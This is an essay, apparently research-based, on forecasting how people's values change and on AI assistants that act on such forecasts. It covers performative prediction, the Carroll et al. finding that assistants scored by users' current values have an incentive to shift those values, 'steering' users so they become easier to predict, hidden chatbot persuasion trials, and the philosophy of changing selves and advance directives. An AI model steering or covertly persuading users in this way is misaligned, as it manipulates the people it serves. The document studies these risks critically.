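The prompts given to GPT-3 put the model in the position of a liberal or a conservative. A forecaster can instead ask the model to predict what such a person would answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two approaches on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 countries. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from a given country, another asked how someone from that country would answer, and a third only mentioned that the user was from there.

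The team measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's answer and the country's actual distribution of answers. They then calculated how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with asking in English without naming a country.

| Model | User from the country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
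| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it made no difference. The gains were modest. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, but it could not have reached zero because the model gave a single answer, while answers within a population vary. Gemini's figure excludes the 21 percent of questions for which it gave no usable answer to the prediction prompt.

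One plausible reason for the difference is that a persona prompt still asks the model for an opinion, so its own usual answer can affect the response. A request for a prediction makes clear that the model's opinion is irrelevant. But all the prompts ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to the model's own view if it was unsure, which may have weakened the effect.

The models did best where countries differ in well-known ways, especially on religion. They did poorly on trust in institutions and on questions about democracy, and they improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the needed adjustments were small. Forecasters of value drift may have the same trouble, since a country's values usually change less in ten years than Jordan's differ from Canada's. Wedgwood and colleagues tested answers that people had already given, so their results don't show whether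 the same wording helps predict future answers.

Larger models should get better at describing what groups think now. Ziems and colleagues found that accuracy in reproducing groups' answers to the World Values Survey improved quickly with more computing power, mainly for populations that are well represented in English web text. Accuracy on their panel task, predicting individuals' later answers, improved more slowly.

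## When a forecast changes the values it predicts

A researcher can keep a forecast sealed and score it years later, but an AI assistant could act on it straight away. Suppose Hanna, now 48, lets an assistant plan her holidays and suggest what to do with her savings. From her record, it predicts that she will grow more cautious, so it shows her hotels instead of mountain huts and savings accounts instead of shares. She chooses from these options and gets used to what she chooses. At the next survey wave, she rates security higher and adventure lower, which matches the forecast, but the assistant's suggestions may have helped cause the change.

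Her values might have changed without the assistant, and her answers are the same either way. If the assistant caused the change, it was an induced shift, which is a change in someone's values caused by the AI system that predicts or serves them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the example of traffic apps, which make a quiet road busier by sending drivers to it.

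Let $D(m)$ be the data that people produce once model $m$ is in use. A model $m^*$ is at a stable point if

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; E_{z \sim D(m^*)}\,[\text{loss}(m; z)].$$

In words, no other model makes smaller errors on the data that result from using $m^*$, so retraining $m^*$ on those data would not change it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same example can be adapted to the assistant. Suppose 60 percent of people with a record like Hanna's would choose a cautious option if left alone. The assistant shows a larger number of cautious options when its forecast is higher, and each percentage point of the forecast above 50 adds 0.3 of a point to the share of people who choose caution. The errors below are Brier scores, so lower is better.

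| Forecast | Share who then choose caution | Error when the assistant acts on the forecast | Error if the forecast stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 | 0.240 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0.242 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 | 0.263 |

The stable point is 64.3 percent. A developer who starts with a forecast of 60 percent sees 63 percent of people choose caution, raises the forecast to 63, sees 63.9 percent, and soon settles at 64.3. The forecast is then exactly right on average, and the new data contain no evidence against it. But it is 4.3 points higher than the share of people who would have chosen caution on their own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

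The forecast of 75 percent is wrong on average but has the lowest error, because it pushes more people towards the same choice, making them easier to predict. If the assistant had left people alone, this forecast would have done worse than giving everyone a 50 percent chance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call gaining accuracy this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". Research on performative prediction doesn't necessarily discourage steering. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about, and a model can do that by steering.

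A forecast can become more accurate by changing the choices it predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI system predicted their choice. The system always predicted one box for some people and always two for others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, because people who kept hearing that they would take two boxes increasingly did so. An observer who saw only the accuracy might have thought that the system was learning about them.

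Low accuracy can mislead too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a system in Wisconsin that warns schools about pupils who are likely to drop out. If schools act on its warnings and keep those pupils, the predictions will look wrong even if the pupils would have dropped out without help.

### Scoring an assistant when values can change

Developers could try to prevent steering by rewarding an assistant for serving its user instead of for accurate forecasts. They would then have to decide which of the user's values to score it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice by changing the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process. In that model, an AI system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, the situation changes to $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed reward function scores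 the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can also change. The total score is

$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the designer has to choose which $\theta$ to use at each step.

Suppose Hanna's assistant picks her holidays for ten years. While she is adventurous, she rates a climbing trip 7 and a hotel holiday 4. If she becomes cautious, she will rate a climbing trip 2 and a hotel holiday 9. A climbing trip keeps her adventurous the following year, while a hotel holiday makes her cautious. Without the assistant, she would have turned cautious in year six. The table shows the scores of three plans under four sets of values.

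| Plan | Her values at the start | Her values each year | Her values at the end | The values she would have had without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing every year | **70** | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Hotels every year | 40 | **85** | **90** | 65 |
| Climbing for five years, then hotels | 55 | 75 | 55 | **80** |

An assistant scored by Hanna's starting values takes her climbing every year, which prevents a change that would otherwise have happened. If it is scored by the values she holds each year or at the end, it books hotels from the start, because a cautious Hanna is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble these last two cases. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement count each click according to what the user wants at the time. Developers train chat models on people's ratings of finished answers, and the answers may have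 influenced those ratings.

Making Hanna cautious loses three points in the first year and gains two in every later year, so it is worthwhile only if the assistant plans at least three years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system scored by current values has an incentive to change someone's values if the change would raise the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning removes that incentive but can create others. For example, a system that ignores the future will choose clickbait because it attracts attention now, even though it reduces trust later.

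Scoring an assistant's actions by a person's starting values doesn't always keep those values fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and so changes his values.

They also consider stricter rules. One forbids any action that would change how the person's values develop. Another allows only plans that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no assistant. Both give strong protection but may leave the assistant with nothing it is allowed to do.

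### The values she would have had

The table's last column looks like a reasonable compromise because it lets Hanna change without rewarding the assistant for changing her. It follows the values she would have developed without the assistant, a path Carroll and colleagues call her natural reward evolution. The next section discusses the ethical question of whether those values deserve priority over her others. The practical difficulty is that the assistant has to forecast them.

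Suppose it wrongly predicts that she would have turned cautious in year three instead of year six. It books climbing trips for two years and hotels after that, and she becomes cautious in year four. Her answers to a survey in year five would appear to confirm the forecast. Her own yearly ratings total 81, higher than the 75 she would have given if the forecast had been correct. But by the values she would have had on her own, the plan scores 71 instead of 80, and neither her survey answers nor her satisfaction reveals the mistake.

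A panel can't directly show how Hanna would have changed without an assistant, because it records only the life she actually led. Panel data from before assistants became common, such as the Dutch value data up to 2020, show how people changed without them. But using those data for the 2030s means assuming that people would have gone on changing in the same way.

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues approximated natural change by how users' preferences would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. They trained a model on past choices to predict how preferences would develop under different recommenders, then penalised recommenders whose choices would suit neither a user's original preferences nor those predicted under random recommendations. The penalty lowered engagement from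 6.4 to 5.5 but raised the recommendations' score, when judged by the preferences predicted under random recommendations, from −1.8 to 4.4.

The team simulated all the users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates, which nobody can do with real people. Random recommendations also aren't the same as no recommender, since a random list of holidays might introduce Hanna to things she would never have looked for.

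### An assistant that follows the past

An assistant can also hold people back without making any forecast. In July 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled assistants that keep an average of what their users have valued so far and draw them back towards it. Reduced to one user and one value, the model has three quantities: the user's values $V$, the assistant's picture of them $M$, and the values that would suit her circumstances best, $E$. At each step,

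$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user, $\alpha$ is how strongly it pulls her towards that picture, and $w$ is how quickly she adapts to her circumstances. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends.

Suppose $E$ moves steadily by $v$ per step. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For $M$ to move by $v$ per step, $\lambda(V - M)$ must equal $v$, so the assistant's picture trails the user by $v/\lambda$ and pulls her back by $\alpha v/\lambda$ at every step. Her circumstances have to overcome that pull and still move her forward by $v$. If $L$ is her distance behind $E$, then $wL - \alpha v/\lambda = v$, which gives

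$$L = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Tomašev and colleagues write the lag in the equivalent form $(\alpha + \lambda)v/(\lambda w)$. With their default settings ($v$ = 0.002, $w$ = 0.05, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice the 0.04 it would be without an assistant. She is therefore 40 steps behind her circumstances instead of 20. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind.

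She would have trouble noticing this, because the gap between her and the assistant is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, however strongly it pulls her. In the model, how much people use an assistant depends only on this gap, so at the default settings she relies on it more than 99 percent of the time while both fall behind. The paper calls this a trust trap. People do seem to trust assistants that agree with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 participants rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy and persuasive.

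Value lock-in, in this model, means that people stay close to their old values after their circumstances change. In one simulation, $E$ jumped by 1.5. People whose assistants pulled weakly soon adapted, while those whose assistants pulled strongly ($\alpha$ = 0.5) were still far behind when the run ended, but it lasted only 150 steps. According to the two equations above, someone needs about 14 steps to close half the gap without an assistant, 25 with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 80 with $\alpha$ at 0.5. So as long as the assistant keeps updating its picture of them, people with strongly pulling assistants also adapt, but slowly, and their circumstances may change again before they finish.

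Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from $E$, but in practice nobody can measure that distance. They also assume in their model that moving towards $E$ is good for people, though they acknowledge that the same drag could protect people if society were moving towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights.

### If the assistant follows a forecast instead

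Replacing $M$ in the second equation with a forecast of $E$ shows what a forecasting assistant would do. If the forecast is always off by $b$, with positive values meaning too far ahead, the lag becomes

$$L = \frac{v - \alpha b}{\alpha + w}.$$

With the default settings, a perfect forecast reduces the lag to 0.013, a third of what it would be without an assistant, so an accurate forecast helps the user adapt. If the forecast is 0.3 too far ahead, she overshoots her circumstances by 0.19, which is further off than the 0.08 by which she trails them with an assistant that follows the past. The forecasting assistant does better than the one that follows the past only if the forecast's error $b$ is between about −0.10 and 0.14.

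The worst case is when a trend ends but the forecast continues it. Suppose Hanna's circumstances stop changing while the forecast keeps moving towards caution. Her values eventually follow it at $\alpha/(\alpha + w)$ times its speed, which is two thirds at the default settings. A tester would see two thirds of the predicted change happen, although only the assistant was causing it. American attitudes to same-sex relations show that long trends can reverse without models predicting it.

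These results depend heavily on $\alpha$, and the default of 0.1 is an assumption. A step in the model also has no fixed length in days or years.

### How much AI systems move people

The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

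| | Shift towards the chatbot's side | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments rarely reached people. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the team added features to encourage economic topics. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 SD, and people whose usual conversations offered more openings for the arguments weren't more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect building up. People in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

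This allows a rough guess at $\alpha$. If the chatbot was pulling people towards a view one SD away, a shift of 0.034 SD in eight weeks is about 0.4 percent of the distance per week. An assistant with that much influence would lengthen Hanna's lag by only about 4 percent if it updated its picture of her by 10 percent a week. It would double her lag only if it updated its picture as slowly as it influenced her, by about 0.4 percent a week. But Velez and colleagues tested arguments against people's views on one policy. An assistant that agrees with Hanna and shapes her everyday choices for years might affect her more, and nobody has measured that.

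Evidence on moral judgments is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those they had rated above 5. Among the 26 people who had rated some acts below 5, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who returned, the average for acts rated above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

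Both shifts were towards the middle of the scale, which regression to the mean would also produce. The comparison acts started near the middle, at about 5.4, so their average would barely change even if high ratings fell and low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A better design would choose the direction of persuasion at random. The study also measured judgments of particular acts, which can change while the values behind them stay the same.

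A record that helps an assistant forecast Hanna's values could also help it change them, because knowing about a person may give it more influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which tailoring arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered a decision from 35 to 59 percent. The tailoring had no detectable effect on how much people liked or trusted the AI system, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed its influence.

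### Separating induced from independent change

Random assignment can separate the two kinds of change, on average. Researchers could make a sealed forecast for every participant and then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The figures here are invented and show the average rise in security values among people the model expected to become more cautious.

| Group | Rise in security values |
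|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10 SD |
| Assistant that ignores the forecast | 0.12 SD |
| Assistant that acts on the forecast | 0.25 SD |

In this example, 0.10 SD of the rise would have happened anyway, using an assistant added 0.02, and acting on the forecast added 0.13. To test whether the model can predict how people's values change, researchers should score its forecasts only in the group without an assistant.

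Most existing trials lack that group. Velez and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot, so their result measures the effect of the hidden instructions, not of using a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Several attitudes towards AI changed over time, mostly regardless of whether the chatbot personalised its answers. Because everyone used a chatbot, the design can't fully separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about relationships for five days.

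Comparing users with people who choose not to use an assistant wouldn't solve this, because the two groups may already have been changing differently. Non-users also have friends and colleagues who use assistants, so AI may influence their values too. Even in a randomised trial, people assigned to go without an assistant might use another company's.

When everyone already has an assistant, a developer can randomise what it does. If the assistant always acts on the same forecast for the same record, the developer may not be able to tell from the data whether a person's circumstances or the assistant's choices caused a change in their values. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress recording every prediction and recommend suitable randomisation. For example, the assistant could show half of the people with records like Hanna's more adventurous options than its forecast suggests. Any later difference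 between the halves would be an induced shift. The developer would be deliberately trying to influence some people's values, so those people should agree to it first.

Small effects also require large trials. With 2,566 people answering the final survey, Velez and colleagues' estimate of 0.034 SD had a standard error of 0.018, and halving that error would take about four times as many people. Making a trial longer is harder than adding people. An eight-week trial can't show what twelve years with an assistant would do, and few people would agree to go without one for that long. Even a twelve-year trial would give only an average for people like Hanna, while designing an assistant to follow the values she would have had without it requires knowing how her own values would have changed.

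## Whether a person's future values should guide choices made now

Suppose that Hanna, at 30, must choose between two savings plans that pay out when she is 42. One pays for a year of travelling and the other for a deposit on a house, and she can't switch later. At 30 she would choose the travelling, but by 42 she will care less about adventure and more about living somewhere secure. An assistant that foresaw this might choose the house for her. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

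1. Some choices take effect years after people make them.
2. What matters in those choices is how well the results fit the person's values at that later time.
3. Models can forecast those values better than by assuming that they won't change.
4. So anyone acting for the person should follow the forecast.

Many choices that take effect late can be changed later. If Hanna could switch plans at 38, the assistant could ask her then. She needs a forecast only for choices she can't postpone or undo.

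Models probably can't forecast one person's values well enough to guide choices made now. The individual forecasts that beat the no-change baseline have done so mostly by moving everyone towards the average, which partly just corrects noise in the first answer. That noise is a reason for the assistant to revise its estimate of Hanna's present values, even if they never change.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the claim that later values are the ones that matter.

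### Ideals and tastes

Thomas Nagel described a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit (1984), in *The Appeal to Full Relativity*, uses this case to argue against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all present and future desires. On that view, the young man shouldn't sign petitions that might embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits outweigh the later regret. Parfit objects that this treats ideals like tastes. If the young man thinks his later ideals are worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as the ideals he thinks are justified.

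Unlike values, tastes don't rest on a judgment of worth, so if Hanna expects to go off coffee, she can stock up on tea without thinking that coffee drinkers are making a mistake. But Parfit doubts that the timing of even these desires is irrelevant. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet. He lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry, and most people would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. He asks why people must give full weight to a desire they don't have yet if they can ignore one they no longer have.

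On Parfit's distinction, a person's future ideals give them less reason to act now than their future tastes do. Schwartz defines values as guiding principles, which makes them more like ideals than tastes. So the better a questionnaire measures values in Schwartz's sense, the less reason a person has to act now on a forecast of their later answers.

Parfit allows for people who expect to grow wiser. If Hanna trusts her later judgment and can predict a particular change of mind, he argues, she has in effect already changed her mind. If she expects her judgment to get worse, the same forecast is a warning. Parfit gives the example of poets, many of whom choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work. Hanna can learn from a forecast how she will probably change, but she has to decide for herself whether the change would be an improvement.

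The cause of the change matters too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He uses the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have unconsciously cut down to what they can get, and contrasts them with wants that people shape deliberately. He doubts that satisfying adaptive preferences shows that people are well treated. Hanna might lose interest in travel because she has seen enough of the world, or because a mortgage and a small child have put it out of reach. A panel would record the same fall in interest in either case. If the mortgage is the cause, an assistant that chooses the house because she will come to want it is helping to create the constraint that makes her want it.

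### How a life feels to the person living it

Some choices affect which values a person will have, so there is no single set of later values to forecast. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. He argues that what counts is how people feel about a life while they are leading it. Suppose this person would rate marriage 6 and single life 7 if they married, but marriage 4 and single life 3 if they stayed single. Bykvist's approach compares the 6 with the 3 and favours marriage, even though the person would then prefer being single.

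*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example that makes it seem natural to compare how much a person would like things under different values. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. A café offers either the first pill followed by sorbet or the second followed by ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever pill you take, but the first option is clearly better.

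"You'll be glad you did it" is a weak argument because it judges both what you get and what you gave up by the values that the choice gave you. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a related worry raised by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a government nudges people into a life-changing experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values.

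Bykvist gives later values a lot of weight, but he is concerned with what is prudent for the person choosing. His approach would reward an assistant for changing the person's values if it were used to score the assistant.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul questions whether people can make such comparisons. Becoming a parent, for example, may teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about, so Paul argues that they can't work out beforehand how much they would value the result. A forecaster could reply with statistics about similar people who became parents. But in Paul's view, someone who decides to have a child because the statistics predict satisfaction is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

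This objection is strongest for experiences a person has never had. At 30, Hanna already knows what it is like to live on a safe street, so she can use a forecast about secure surroundings without relying on strangers to tell her what security is worth.

### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who have to make a joint decision. The value of an option $a$ is

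$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a,s).$$

$P(s)$ is the probability that the person now gives to outcome $s$, given that they choose $a$. $U_i$ is how much the self at time $i$ values that outcome, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and may differ between outcomes. Forecasts affect the probabilities. Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs, because someone deciding for a group can fairly use their own best estimate of the facts, but the other members could complain if the decider used only their own values.

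In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values independence too much to enjoy police work now, but research suggests that the training would make her value conformity more. Suppose she always rates the conservation job 6, but rates police work 2 before the training changes her and 18 afterward.

| Weight on her later values | Police | Conservation |
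|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.8 | 6 |

Aneri could know exactly how her values would change and still not know what to do, because the answer changes when the weight she gives her future values passes one quarter.

The same rule shows how certain a forecast must be before it should change a decision. Suppose Hanna rates the year of travelling 8 and the house 4 at age 30. If she becomes cautious, she will rate them 3 and 9 at 42, and otherwise her ratings will stay the same. If $w$ is the weight on her later values and $p$ is the probability that she becomes cautious, travelling scores $8 - 5wp$ and the house scores $4 + 5wp$. The house scores higher only if $wp$ is more than 0.4. With equal weight on her present and later values, the assistant must be more than 80 percent sure that she will become cautious. If her later values get a weight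 of 0.4 or less, even a certain forecast would not make the house score higher.

Nobody in 2008 could have been 80 percent sure of such a reversal, because the average fall among women like Hanna was small.

Pettigrew considers the objection that giving every self equal weight rewards people for adapting to bad conditions. Suppose an activist rates life under an oppressive government at 2. If she campaigns, she can improve conditions enough that her past, present and future selves would all rate life at 4. If she learns to accept the government instead, her past and present selves would rate life at 2 and her future self would rate it at, say, 9. Acceptance has the higher average, 4.3 compared with 4, so she should accept the government if every self gets equal weight.

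In reply, Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones. He applies this to Fernando, who can commit 10 percent of his pension to charity but expects to want the money for his children when he retires. If Fernando discounted his later self only for distance in time, a strong enough later wish could still outweigh his present one, whereas a discount based on how much his values have changed gives a more extreme later wish less weight.

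This reply also limits how useful forecasts of value drift can be. The bigger the predicted change, the less the later values count. Forecasts of small changes would count for more, but they rarely affect a decision.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that weights this flexible offer little guidance. In Burri's reversed version of the pension case, Fernanda would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity when she retires. Giving more weight to values closer to her present ones favours the portraits, but it seems reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can include that consideration, but then a moral judgment settles the choice and the formula only records it. Pettigrew accepts that rationality places few limits on the weights and sees his task as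 describing what people might consider when setting them. Burri agrees that no decision theory could do much better.

A technical problem is that the advice can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew describes an adoption that scores 2, against 1 for not adopting. When he splits the adoption into two possibilities, an introverted child and an extroverted one, and lets the parent's values shift as evidence about the child comes in, its score falls to 0. His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. A forecaster with 21 survey answers has far too little information to do that.

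### Binding a later self

Forecasts can also be a reason to resist one's later values. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. In middle age he changes his mind and tells her he releases her from the promise.

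Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that she made hers to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband can't speak for him. This fits Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit distinguishes the middle-aged Russian, whose judgment is clear, from a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, so the friend can refuse a later request without thinking of him as a different person.

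Weak connections between selves also support the opposite conclusion. If the older man is almost a different person, the young man is giving away an inheritance that is hardly his. And if a young landowner feared becoming generous and asked his wife for the same promise, few people would want her to keep it. The merits of the ideals and the interests of the peasants seem to explain more of our reaction than which self came first.

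A forecast that someone will lose compassion raises the same problem, even without a document or a promise. Ruth, a hypothetical nurse, gives a tenth of her salary to a refugee charity. Her assistant predicts that in fifteen years she will care much less about strangers. It could move the money into her pension now, as the later Ruth would prefer. Bykvist's approach can't settle whether it should, because the approach concerns what is good for Ruth, and her compassion mostly benefits other people. On Parfit's view, Ruth can regard the change as a corruption and give it no weight. An assistant acting for her should do the same unless she tells it otherwise.

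The assistant should first doubt its forecast. Self-transcendence rose slightly with age in the German panels, so a prediction that Ruth will become callous goes against the average trend and needs strong evidence. If the evidence is good, the assistant could tell her, and she could then reduce her hours or commit money to the charity. But telling her is risky, because people who repeatedly heard an AI system predict their choices moved towards those predictions.

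### How stable are treatment wishes?

Doctors and relatives already have to make choices based on the predicted wishes of patients who can't decide for themselves. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions when doctors need an answer. Some have written an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept or who should decide for them, but most have not.

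*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that asked 5,711 patients more than once about treatment, the aims of their care or where they wanted to die. In ten studies, at least half the patients changed their answer at some point. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier.

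That conclusion may overstate how much people's wishes change. The review counts a patient as unstable after a single change, and where a study gave several figures, it used the highest. Suppose every patient has a fixed wish but gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time. Two interviews would show a change in 18 percent of patients, and seven would show one in 52 percent. That increase of about 7 percentage points per extra interview matches what Murali and colleagues found in the better studies. They found no link between the length of a study and the amount of change, though slow drift should produce one. The evidence is weak either way because that analysis included only 15 studies.

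Some of the changes were probably real. In several studies, patients' wishes shifted with their health, distress or understanding of their illness. Stability also depends on what patients are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Of these, 61 percent did not change how much importance they gave to extending life, compared with at least 80 percent for each of five other aims, such as comfort and independence.

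### How well do relatives know?

When there is no directive, relatives usually have to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates it into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim that this is the right choice. Researchers test the factual part by asking patients and relatives the same hypothetical questions. An older review, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, found that relatives were right 68 percent of the time. Relatives chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve accuracy. In the studies covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement was 71 percent.

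*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of Swiss couples over 50. Of the 667 respondents, 27.3 percent were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. Only 8.4 percent were wrong about whether their partner would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovering the ability to decide. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather or very well.

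In the same sample, 94.6 percent would refuse the life-prolonging treatment, 63.3 percent would want resuscitation, and 59.1 percent would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Assuming that everyone wants what most people want would get about 2.2 of the three answers right. People who had lived with their partners for years did worse, averaging 1.9, partly because they could also answer that they had no idea.

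The majority rule would be wrong about every one of the 37 percent who don't want resuscitation, whereas relatives have a chance of knowing that someone is unusual. These studies also measure how well relatives infer the wishes patients hold now, so they don't show how well anyone predicts what a patient will want after years of illness.

### Dementia and the earlier self

Even a clear directive may not settle what to do if the patient has changed since writing it. The best-known example is based on Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed cheerful and enjoyed her days. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a woman like her who, years earlier, signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. The imagined woman now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

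Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their critical interests, which concern what makes their lives as a whole go well. Margo can still enjoy things but can no longer judge what kind of life she wants to have led. She made that judgment when she was able to, and Dworkin thinks respecting her autonomy means respecting that judgment now.

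The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 reply. She doubts that most people have a settled view of how their whole lives should go. People who write directives often know little about what dementia is like, and by the time they could learn, they can no longer revise their instructions. She argues that doctors should protect the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and has no wish to die.

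Bykvist's emphasis on how a life feels to the person leading it fits Dresser's position. Parfit's ideas can support either Dworkin or Dresser. The Russian's wife stayed loyal to her husband's earlier self, as Dworkin would. But if few connections of memory and character remain between the woman who signed the directive and the woman who is now ill, her earlier self may have little authority over her present one.

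It also matters whether the patient's values have really changed. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest when he is terrified on his deathbed, and Brenda, an atheist who converts in front of a Michelangelo sculpture and has a fatal car accident on the way home. He thinks Brenda's values have changed, while Bill is only tempted to act against his own. Margo's case fits neither description, because illness has removed much of her ability to hold the kind of values she had before.

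A forecast would be most useful before someone signs an advance directive. If people could learn that others with dementia similar to theirs often seem content, some would change their directives and others would keep them. Keeping a directive despite knowing this would answer part of Dresser's objection.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

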